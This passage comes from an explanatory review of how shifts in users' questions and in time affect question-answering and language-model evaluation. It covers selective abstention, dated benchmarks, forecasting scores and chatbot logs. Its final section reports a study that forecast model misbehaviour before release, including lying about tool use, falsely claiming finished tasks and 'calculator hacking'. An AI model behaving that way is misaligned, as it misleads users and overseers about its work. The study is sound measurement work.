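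The correlation with the shortcut ranking was 0.70 for SQuAD's own validation questions and slightly better, at 0.75, for NewsQA, a set of questions on news articles. It was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. One reason for the low correlations is that different datasets can contain the same shortcuts. Models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA relied on them about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. A model that uses a shortcut will score higher on a test set containing the same shortcut, wherever the text comes from.

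### Declining to answer

So far, each test set has come from a single source. A help desk gets familiar and unfamiliar questions together, and the model could decline the ones it is likely to get wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested this on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from another dataset, so β was 0.5 in the blend formula from the first section.

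Their model, a version of BERT trained on SQuAD, answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those from the five other datasets. Models are usually made to decline a question when the probability they assign to their chosen answer falls below a threshold, but unfamiliar questions make this method unreliable. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the answers at that level concern unfamiliar questions, 76.5% of them will be right, and if half do, only 62.5% will. The same threshold therefore lets through more errors as the share of unfamiliar questions grows.

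Kamath and colleagues trained a simpler program, called a calibrator, to predict whether each of the model's answers was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, so its training included unfamiliar questions, but not the unfamiliar kind used in the test. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of questions while keeping 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities.

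Out of 1,000 mixed questions, the model alone would get about 401 wrong. With the calibrator, the system answers 561 and gets 112 of those wrong. It declines the other 439, about 150 of which the model would have answered correctly. The error stream shrinks by more than two thirds, though the model itself has not improved, and some customers who would have received a correct answer now have to wait for a person.

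The calibrator was hardly better than the model's own probabilities when all the questions came from SQuAD or when none did. If the developers had 2,000 examples from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions, adding them to the model's training data worked better than using them for a calibrator. Once the company has collected enough router questions with correct answers, it should probably train the model on them.

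Some of the answers counted as errors were acceptable. In one pairing of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers that the calibrator had trusted but the answer key marked wrong. Of these, 62 were valid alternatives or slightly longer or shorter versions of the expected answer. A change of source can therefore inflate the error count because the new answer key follows different conventions.

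More recent methods choose the threshold with a guarantee on the error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold on a set of calibration questions, adds a margin for chance, and chooses the most permissive threshold at which the total stays within a target. Like the Hoeffding interval, this guarantee no longer holds once the mixture of questions has changed.

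### Material newer than the model

The models in these experiments learned question answering largely from one dataset. Current language models train on a large part of the web, so it is harder to say which questions are out-of-distribution for them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) addresses this difficulty with real users' prompts. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large models tolerate mild changes in wording or subject but can fail abruptly on severe ones, such as another language or highly specialised jargon.

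Time still gives a fairly clear boundary, because a model's training data ends at a cutoff date. In *RealFactBench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o was 70.07% accurate on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% accurate on claims from 2025 on. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) found that models did markedly worse on facts that appeared after training, especially when a question required combining several facts. Larger models and access to search recovered only part of the loss. *OKBench* (2025), which generates new questions from the news, found that search also narrows the gap between small and large models.

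The date of a fact isn't enough to tell whether a model knows it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tested. Without search, one model still answered 24 of 103 questions about these facts correctly, presumably by inference or lucky guesses. *FutureBench* (2026), which covers 3,629 items on events from 2020 to 2026, first asks each model every question without supporting text to find out what it can answer, instead of assuming this from the dates.

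A lower score after the cutoff also has several possible causes. The model may have seen the answers to the older questions, or it may know more about periods close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that scores on dated questions alone cannot separate these causes from real skill. Doing so requires outside information, such as an exact cutoff date or a matched set of questions that cannot have leaked. They found no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models whose scores had seemed to suggest it. GPT-4o's 21-point drop is therefore weak evidence that it had memorised the older claims.

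Other, more direct evidence of leakage weakens the reassuring result about SQuAD. SQuAD's test set was private, but many popular test sets are now on the open web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a public training corpus for test questions and classed 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, as contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 test sets and found that some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Scoring those questions as zero lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking of models. The company's 5,000 test questions are safer as long as it keeps them private and out of the training data.

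### Two dates for every question

Liška and colleagues designed StreamingQA to test how models cope with new information. Each question has two dates, the day the news article containing the answer was published and the day the question is supposed to be asked. The test questions are all set in 2020, while the articles date from 2007 to 2020.

About half the questions are about recent news. For these, the researchers picked an article published between December 2019 and December 2020 and a question date up to 30 days after it. For the others, they picked an article from anywhere in the 14 years and a question date in 2020 that was no earlier than the article. One such question, dated 28 April 2020, is about which soft drinks company sponsored the racing driver Mark Webber's team, and comes from a March 2010 article. Annotators wrote 8,758 of the test questions to fit their articles and dates,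 and a language model generated another 27,620.

The two halves measure learning and forgetting separately. Liška and colleagues trained a closed-book model on news up to the end of 2019 and then compared three versions of it: one left unchanged, one trained further on each month's articles, and one retrained from scratch on all the articles through 2020. Monthly training improved answers about recent news and left answers about the past mostly unchanged. Full retraining did as well or better, but one month's update took 95% fewer training steps.

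Adding new articles to an open-book system's searchable store brought most of the improvement, and updating the model as well brought a little more. Giving the search program the dates of questions and articles cut the typical time between the article it found and the correct one from 1,101 days to 41 on recent questions.

### Forecasting a test score

Averaging performance over many years hides any variation with the date of the material. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, asked how well a past test score predicts the next one and how quickly it becomes outdated.

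They began with the text itself. For each year of three large web collections, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters and tested it on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of using the wrong year is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) accounts for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. The difference grew smoothly with the distance between the two years. It was also larger when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one, which is the only order possible in deployment.

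They then tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, and six were Qwen3 models running in a mode that reasons before answering. Only three of the datasets, StreamingQA, BioASQ and FinQA (on company earnings reports), test question answering. The other tasks include classifying patents, matching legal citations, summarising medical papers and rating software vulnerabilities.

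The researchers use a backtest, a method borrowed from finance that tries out a forecasting rule on past data. Suppose a model scores 80, 78, 75, 73 and 70% on questions from 2015 to 2019. The researchers hide all later scores and forecast 2020. The average of the five past scores gives 75.2%, the latest score gives 70%, and a straight line through all five gives 67.7%. If the true score is 68%, the three forecasts are off by 7.2, 2 and 0.3 points. The researchers then add the true 2020 score to the history, forecast 2021, and continue to the end of the data. Each rule's error is the average size of its misses over all models, datasets and periods. A forecast needed at least five years or twelve months of unbroken history.

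In percentage points, the mean errors were:

| Forecasting rule | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Latest score only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using only the latest score cut the mean error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones, compared with averaging all past scores. Chronos-2, a neural network trained to forecast many kinds of time series, did best in both cases. Exponential smoothing is much simpler. It adjusts the previous forecast ŷ_t part of the way towards the latest score y_t:

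ŷ_(t+1) = α · y_t + (1 − α) · ŷ_t

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it is the same as using the latest score.

Smoothing probably helps more with monthly scores because they are noisier. StreamingQA, for example, averages 108 questions for each month with data, and a 50% accuracy measured on 108 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Suppose the model's true accuracy is constant and each score has a chance error with variance σ². Using the latest score to predict the next one then gives an expected squared error of 2σ², because both scores contain noise. Using the average of n scores gives only σ²(1 + 1/n). The latest score predicts better only when true accuracy has drifted enough to outweigh that difference.

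When Thomas and colleagues used past scores as forecasts, large misses became more common with each year of the score's age. Monthly scores showed that accuracy declined gradually, with no age at which a score suddenly became useless. The worst tenth of misses grew most, and the threshold for that tenth rose by 2.5 points as the score's age went from one month to 48.

Most of these differences are small. Using the latest yearly score instead of the average reduces the error by about one point, but the company's weekly audit of 200 questions has a margin of error of 4 points either way, so the company would have to pool several weeks of audits to detect a change of that size. The gain was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated programming problems, where using the latest monthly score cut the mean error from 15.5 points to 8.5. Part of the change there could come from models having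 trained on the older problems, but the latest score still reduced the error by 39% when the researchers used only problems from after each model's cutoff for both the history and the forecast.

### Newer is not always harder

Thomas and colleagues also tested two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two of the datasets. In SCIDOCA, a model must work out which papers belong at the citation marks in a paragraph. Both models did worse on more recent papers in SCIDOCA but better on later years in StreamingQA. On both datasets, performance on the most recent year was the best single predictor of performance on the next.

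Another test built from news showed the opposite trend. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) used daily news to generate questions that asked models to predict events. Accuracy fell between January 2020 and December 2024, even when the models received recent articles. The company can't assume that its model will get worse at a fixed rate, or at all, so it has to measure how accuracy changes on its own questions.

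The StreamingQA result also needs careful interpretation because each question has two dates, the date of the article and the date the question was supposedly asked. Thomas and colleagues used only the half of the test about the past and grouped the questions by article date. The rising scores mean that GPT-5.6 answered questions about 2019 news better than questions about 2008 news, though all were supposedly asked in 2020. Both models came out in 2026, so none of this news was new to them. The scores may have risen because the web contains more text about later events. The result is weak evidence of how well a model released in 2008 would have answered the questions people asked in 2019.

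Much the same applies to the whole backtest. Although it withholds later scores from the forecasting rule, it doesn't keep later text out of the models' training data. A Llama model from 2024 was probably trained on a great deal of text written after the 2012 papers in the test. Except on the programming problems with cutoff controls, the backtest mainly measures how a score varies with the age of the material, which is related to, but not the same as, the ageing of a released model.

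### Choosing which model to release

A forecast can also help the company choose between models. Thomas and colleagues used each forecasting rule to pick the model with the highest predicted score from a shortlist, then checked whether that model did best in the next period. They repeated this for every possible shortlist of each size. They also counted large mistakes, in which the chosen model scored more than two points below the best one. With yearly scores, the rules that accounted for time roughly halved the number of large mistakes.

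Averaging past scores failed worst on a task of sorting scientific papers into subjects. The average favoured Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years of the test, although Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. The average still included many older years in which Llama had led.

With monthly scores, using only the latest one made the choice of model worse than averaging did, even though it made the forecasts more accurate. To explain this, Thomas and colleagues split the forecast error for model m in period t into two parts:

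e_(m,t) = ē_t + ẽ_(m,t)

Here ē_t is the average error across all 19 models, and ẽ_(m,t) is the rest of model m's error. If every forecast is three points too high, the models stay in the right order, so only ẽ_(m,t) can change which model looks best. Using the latest monthly score reduced the total error by 19.8% but reduced ẽ_(m,t) by only 3.3%. Chronos-2 reduced ẽ_(m,t) by 23.3% and did improve the choice of model.

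The age of the training data also mattered. Thomas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of examples either from all previous years or from the latest year alone. Training on the latest year's examples made the model 2.63 points more accurate on average in the following year. The researchers leave to future work the use of such forecasts to time new tests and training data.

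### From dated documents to users' questions

A test set for a later date can keep the same questions and change the documents. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They searched for answers in two versions of the same ten collections of code and documentation, from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own collection had shrunk by two thirds by the later date, but the ten collections together still supported complete answers to all but one question, mostly because related projects had come to cover the same topics.

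The search models also ranked in nearly the same order in both years when scored on how many relevant documents they found (Kendall correlation 0.978), though the order changed more when they were scored on how much of each answer the documents covered (0.692). The old questions were therefore still useful for comparing search models. But they were all asked by 2024, so they can't be used to tell whether users in 2025 were asking about something else.

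Dated test sets also do not reproduce the mixture of real questions. For the patent and medical tasks, Thomas and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from each year, regardless of how many people needed answers about them. StreamingQA's even split between recent and past news was a design choice, as was the half-and-half mixture used by Kamath and colleagues.

A single monthly score also doesn't show which questions the model got wrong or when. Suppose the broadband company's model gets 10% of 1,000 questions wrong in both May and June. In May, the 100 errors are spread over 50 topics. In June, 60 of the 100 errors concern the router, and 40 of those occur on the evening after a faulty software update. A forecast based on May's score would predict June's score exactly, but it would give staff no warning that sending out one corrected answer that evening could prevent many of the month's errors.

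## What records of real users show

The log of a working service records how often people ask each question and when, which a test set built in advance can't reproduce. Few companies publish their logs, so much of the research relies on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. People who agreed to share their conversations got free access to the models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The original version contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, each with a time, an anonymised internet address and a rough location. Nobody checked whether the answers were right, so WildChat doesn't show which questions the models got wrong.

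### Training on one group and testing on another

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, two Dartmouth College researchers, Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum, used WildChat to study what happens when a model meets users unlike those it learned from. They took the first prompt and first reply from each English conversation and dropped repeated prompts, which left about 479,000 pairs. They then divided these in three ways:

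- by time, into 12 consecutive blocks of equal size, which they call months;
- by user, into eight groups based on when an address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day;
- by place, into nine regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Each experiment pairs a training set with test prompts from a different period, user group or region. For example, it might train a model on prompts from months 0 to 3 and test it on prompts from month 7, or train it on prompts from Tokyo and test it on prompts from California. There are 192 pairings: 64 across time, 56 between user groups and 72 between regions. They draw on 27 distinct training sets, and Seegmiller and Preum trained three base models on each, making 81 models. Each set contains 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for regions. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts each set once for every pairing and base model that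 uses it, while the 27 sets together contain about 225,000.

The comparison model in each pairing is an "oracle", the same base model trained on the same number of prompts from the target setting. In the Tokyo example, the oracle trained on Californian prompts, none of them in the test. GPT-4o read both models' replies to 100 test prompts and chose the better reply or declared a tie. The oracle can be wrong, and its only advantage is having trained on the kind of prompts in the test.

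### How MAUVE compares two sets of prompts

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the prompts themselves differed, mainly with a score called MAUVE. They took 1,000 prompts from each side and used the language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar prompts. MAUVE groups the embeddings into clusters and calculates what share of each sample falls into each cluster. For the broadband company, last year's shares P might be 80% billing and 20% connections, and this year's shares Q might be 50% each.

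The next step is to blend the two:

R_λ = λ · P + (1 − λ) · Q

The distance of P from the blend is its Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P ‖ R_λ) = Σ P(k) · log(P(k) / R_λ(k))

where the sum runs over the clusters k. It is zero when P and the blend are the same. The same formula gives the distance of Q from the blend. MAUVE converts both distances to a scale on which 1 means no difference, plots one against the other as λ goes from 0 to 1, and takes the area under the curve. Two identical samples score 1, and two samples with no cluster in common score close to 0.

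The averages over all three base models were:

| Training and test prompts differ by | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random splits) | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

The random splits show how much difference to expect when nothing has changed, and compared with them, all three kinds of difference are clearly real. The scores depend on details such as the number of clusters, so a score of 0.54 doesn't mean that 54% of the prompts stayed the same. Language may also account for some of the regional difference. One of the paper's examples from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to be English only.

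MAUVE looks at prompts and ignores answers, so it would have shown no shift when the broadband company moved its payment date.

### What the 73% counts

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the average of the loss rates in the table, so models lost an average of 73% of their comparisons with the oracle. This does not measure a fall in accuracy, because a model could lose every comparison without making a mistake if its replies were slightly less thorough.

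The effect of time is much smaller than the headline suggests. If the older model and the oracle had been equally good, each would have won about 41% of the comparisons. The older model lost 44%, less than four points more. Leaving out ties, it won 46% of the time. Seegmiller and Preum found that it tended to lose more often as the gap between training and testing grew. However, the loss rates for individual pairings had a standard deviation of only 5 points, about what chance would produce with 100 prompts, so the effect of a longer gap must be modest.

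Even this small disadvantage may come partly from the WildChat replies the models learned from, and not only from the prompts. WildChat offered GPT-4 alongside the weaker GPT-3.5 only after October 2023, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), so an oracle trained on later months may have had better replies to imitate.

The base models date from 2024 and have 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak by current standards. Stronger models might depend less on having seen similar prompts, but in the study the 14-billion-parameter model did no better relative to its oracle than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

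### Why the shift score doesn't rank the harm

User groups differed less than time periods according to MAUVE, yet models lost about twice as often between user groups as between time periods. The study's other three measures also ranked user groups as the least different and regions as the most. They are based on how typical each prompt is, how well a model predicts its text, and how many phrases the samples share. A company could not have learned from any of the four measures that a new group of users posed a greater risk than the passing of a few months.

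A similarity score can still help compare shifts of the same kind. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two regions, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts instead of the usual 88%.

Part of the contrast between time and user groups comes from how Seegmiller and Preum chose the training data. The oracle for month 7 trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, so only about 1,250 of its 10,000 prompts came from month 7. About half came from months 0 to 3, which the older model also trained on. For user groups, all 10,000 of the oracle's prompts came from the group in the test, and none of the prompts used to train the comparison model did. The time result is therefore closer to what the broadband company would gain by retraining on everything it has collected, while the user-group result is closer to what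 would happen if it opened a help desk for business customers with a model trained only on households' prompts.

A model from another user group won less than 2% of the time, which is still surprising because both models started from the same base and made a single pass through their training data. Differences in the quality of the training sets can't explain it, since each group's model served as the oracle in some pairings and as the outsider in others. The oracle may have won so often because it had trained on near copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but prompts that differed by one word would remain, and they noticed that heavy users often sent the same prompt with small changes.

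A control could show how much of the loss comes from the shift. Two models trained on separate samples from the same user group should win equally often on that group's prompts. If one won consistently, the cause would have to be the procedure, such as a judge that favors the first reply it reads. The paper uses random splits as a control for MAUVE but gives no loss rates for them. The 87% and 88% figures are reasonable evidence that models do worse with unfamiliar users, but they are a poor measure of how much worse.

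### Whether users change or new users arrive

If the broadband company's questions change over a year, either its customers have started asking for different things or different customers have arrived. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated these two explanations using 2024 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. To show how the whole population changed, they took about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September. They also collected every conversation that 11,905 users had over the same months. To find people who were probably new, they left out anyone who had used Copilot between January and March.

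Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Messages also became about one and a half times as complex, judged by sentence length. Individuals changed far less. Their messages became only 6% to 10% more complex over the course of their use, and their kinds of task stayed mostly the same. People who joined later behaved differently from the start. Heavy users also differed from light users from their first conversations, so their habits were not mainly the result of practice.

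This suggests that the company should track who its new customers are. A rise in their number, or a marketing campaign aimed at a new group, could be an early sign that its model needs testing on different questions. The balance may differ elsewhere, since the evidence about new users comes only from six months of Copilot data.

Stable habits don't mean that people keep asking the same questions. Zhu and colleagues followed 2,032 regular WildChat users and separated what each person requested from how they phrased it. For a user's i-th session, they fitted these averages:

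kinds of request ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898

kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 · log(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 sessions, a typical user had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. New kinds of request kept appearing at a steady rate, and users did not become more like one another. The data leaves out direct factual questions, such as who is prime minister of Canada, so the rate of new kinds of request at a help desk could be quite different.

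Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users covered 10% to 30% fewer broad categories by the last quarter of their history. This is probably consistent with the steady supply of new requests, because each category can contain many different requests. A person who settles on using the chatbot for emails can keep asking for new ones.

When WildChat users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. Updating a model can therefore change how people ask questions as well as which errors the model makes, so complaints from before and after the update are harder to compare.

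Studies disagree on how users' phrasing is changing. In a small sample of contrasting prompts, Seegmiller and Preum found later ones longer and more structured, and Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, found that later WildChat prompts included more context. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the later ones were more fragmentary and that users more often left the requested action unstated. The first two studies use WildChat conversations up to May 2024, while the third uses a different collection that runs to 2025, so together they don't establish a general trend that a company could plan around.

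### Volunteers and power users

WildChat's users had to find a page on a developers' website and agree to share what they typed. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with Copilot users and found that even people who used WildChat on only a few days resembled Copilot's heaviest users:

| Subject of conversation | Light Copilot users | Light WildChat users |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
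| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |

The last two subjects are probably the closest to what people ask a broadband company, and WildChat has the least of them. WildChat also doesn't reliably distinguish individual users, because one internet address may belong to a whole office and one person may use several. This adds error to every WildChat result about individuals, including Seegmiller and Preum's user groups.

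### The same prompt a hundred thousand times

Some of the traffic comes from computer programs. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, and Hicke and Tomlinson noticed very large spikes in its traffic. They searched for templates, defined as an identical 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. The 774 templates they found account for 39% of the dataset. The most common sets up a chatbot character for a gaming group and occurs about 200,000 times. The true share of automated traffic is probably higher, because unusually many conversations remained in the same months after the templates were removed.

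This kind of repetition distorts a random test. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations from WildChat-4.8M, about 63 would come from the most common template, while nearly all its other copies would be available for training. A model trained on those copies would have seen thousands of questions like the 63 in the test, and those 63 would show little more about its performance than a few separate questions would. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help, because each copy ends differently.

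Templates can also make it look as if the model's ability has changed. Suppose a model answers 90% of templated questions correctly and 60% of the others. When 39% of questions are templated, its overall score is 71.7%. If the programs stop sending questions, the score falls to 60%, even though neither the model nor what people ask has changed. Maintainers can guard against both problems by keeping all copies of a template on the same side of the split and by reporting a score per template alongside the score per message. The score per message still matters because a wrong answer sent 10,000 times may do a great deal of harm, even if a single correction might fix it.

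The 39% figure doesn't apply to Seegmiller and Preum's data, which ends in May 2024, because most templated traffic came after September 2024. One exception is a template for requesting prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which accounts for nearly 146,000 conversations in WildChat-4.8M. Seegmiller and Preum print it as an example of how prompts had become longer and more structured by month 9. Some of the shift they measured over time may therefore come from this one template.

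### Bursts and seasons

Search engines have kept logs for much longer than chatbots have. Lin and Mishne (2012), in *A Study of "Churn" in Tweets and Real-Time Search Queries (Extended Version)*, studied every search on Twitter's website in October 2011. On average, 81% of the ten most common searches had dropped out of the top ten by the next day. The figure was 11% in a sample of AOL web searches from 2006.

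Twitter caused much of this turnover itself by listing trending topics on its site and counting each click on one as a search. Without those clicks, daily turnover fell to 44%. The broadband company could cause a similar burst by emailing every customer about the new payment date, so its maintainers should know when such emails go out.

After Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs died on 5 October, searches for "steve jobs" rose rapidly, reaching 15% of all searches at the peak. Lin and Mishne compared each five-minute interval with the one before it and found that searches became more alike during the burst, because so many people were looking for the same thing. An alarm that only compares neighbouring intervals could therefore miss such an event, whereas a comparison with the same hour on an ordinary day would reveal it. Related searches faded at different speeds, some steeply and others irregularly,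 so no single rule for discounting old queries would have suited them all.

Other changes are easier to predict. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays, and the order reversed at weekends. Some school subjects became less common in summer, and questions about relationships jumped on Valentine's Day. The study ranks topics without giving their shares. It also covers only one summer, so it can't show how closely one year repeats another.

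A small service can depend even more on the calendar. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* describes a chatbot for a university physics course.

A 2026 study of a course chatbot counted 19 requests on 8 September 2024, 57 around the 20th, when the course reached quantum mechanics, and 92 on the 26th, the day of the first exam. The teacher knew the exam date in advance, so anyone maintaining the chatbot could have tested it on the exam topics a week earlier.

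### New words and new questions

Google reports that 15% of the searches it receives each day are new. The share was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller had expected AI to raise the share, but it has stayed at about 15%. So even a service with billions of past queries can't prepare for every wording in advance.

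However, a new wording may express an old question. *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (2023) describes three successive collections of 753, 860 and 910 queries from the French search engine Qwant. Only 124 queries appear in all three, although the organisers used the same topics throughout. Much of the turnover was therefore in how people searched for the same subjects.

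If the broadband company counted every unfamiliar sentence as a sign of change, it would raise many false alarms. Grouping questions by meaning would reduce them.

### Substitutes for a correct answer

Because logs rarely include correct answers, researchers use other signals. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), a competition that tests search systems on monthly snapshots of Qwant's traffic, uses clicks to estimate which documents are relevant. Clicks are plentiful and need no annotators, but they don't show whether a page is correct, since a customer may click on a help page, follow its outdated instructions and never return.

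Another substitute is to have a language model judge whether each conversation achieved its purpose. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini for this, then labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves, choosing equal numbers that the model had labelled completed, partly completed and not completed. The researchers agreed with each other on 62% of the conversations, while the model's labels matched one researcher's on 52% and the other's on 39%. After adjusting for how common each label was in the full dataset, they estimated that the model's labels would match theirs on 72% and 81% of conversations.

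Many of the disagreements concerned conversations without a definite task, such as a user typing only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the completion score mainly as a measure of how concrete the request was. The score in a company's log could rise because customers are asking clearer questions, even if the model gives just as many wrong answers.

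## Forecasting failures from ordinary traffic and from past failures

Before the broadband company replaces its model, staff can also test the new version on logged customer questions. They could use a random sample from last month or questions that earlier versions got wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches at OpenAI and checked the forecasts from each against how the models behaved after release. It counted misbehaviour, such as abusive language or lies about using a tool, not wrong answers.

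### Replaying recent conversations

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model, X, will misbehave once it replaces the current model, Y. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They delete Y's reply to each message and everything after it, and X generates a new reply to the remaining conversation, called the prefix. A third model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each new reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast for misbehaviour c, written r_c(X → Y), is the share of replies that show it. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading instructions to X's real replies to get the actual rate, r_c(X).

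The simulation replaces only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out any change in how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine concern conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

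The alternative was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. It is similar to the broadband company's file of past errors and covers nine of the harmful-content categories.

### Which way the rates moved

Williams and colleagues first tried to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model. Nine categories and three model changes gave 27 cases, and in 13 of these the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

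Past failures can mislead forecasts because a new model can do worse on them while doing better on the requests people usually make. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3. On the hard prompts collected from past failures, however, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

The percentages rest on little evidence. The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and three of those five concern extremist content. No model failed any of the hard prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change each time. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. Extremist content was also rare in real traffic, at no more than 5 per 100,000 replies, so its measured changes depend on a few examples. For the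 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is little better than chance.

### How common each failure would be

A company deciding whether to release a model also wants to know how often it will fail. The simulation gives a rate directly. The hard prompts don't, because their makers chose them for being difficult, so Williams and colleagues had to convert the scores. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

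log(rate in real traffic) = α · log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's hard-prompt result into the formula. Three points are very few for estimating the two numbers α and β. The third forecast was simply that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | Actual | Simulation | Hard prompts | Previous model's rate |
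|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from the hard prompts in six of the nine categories they share. On non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the hard prompts, so the formula's forecast was 16 times too low. The error was proportionally even larger for extremist content, where the hard prompts gave a forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 4.6.

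OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. It reports a median error factor of 1.5 for the simulation. If the actual rate is 10, for example, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error factor of 1.5.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for each category was

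−(K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)) / N

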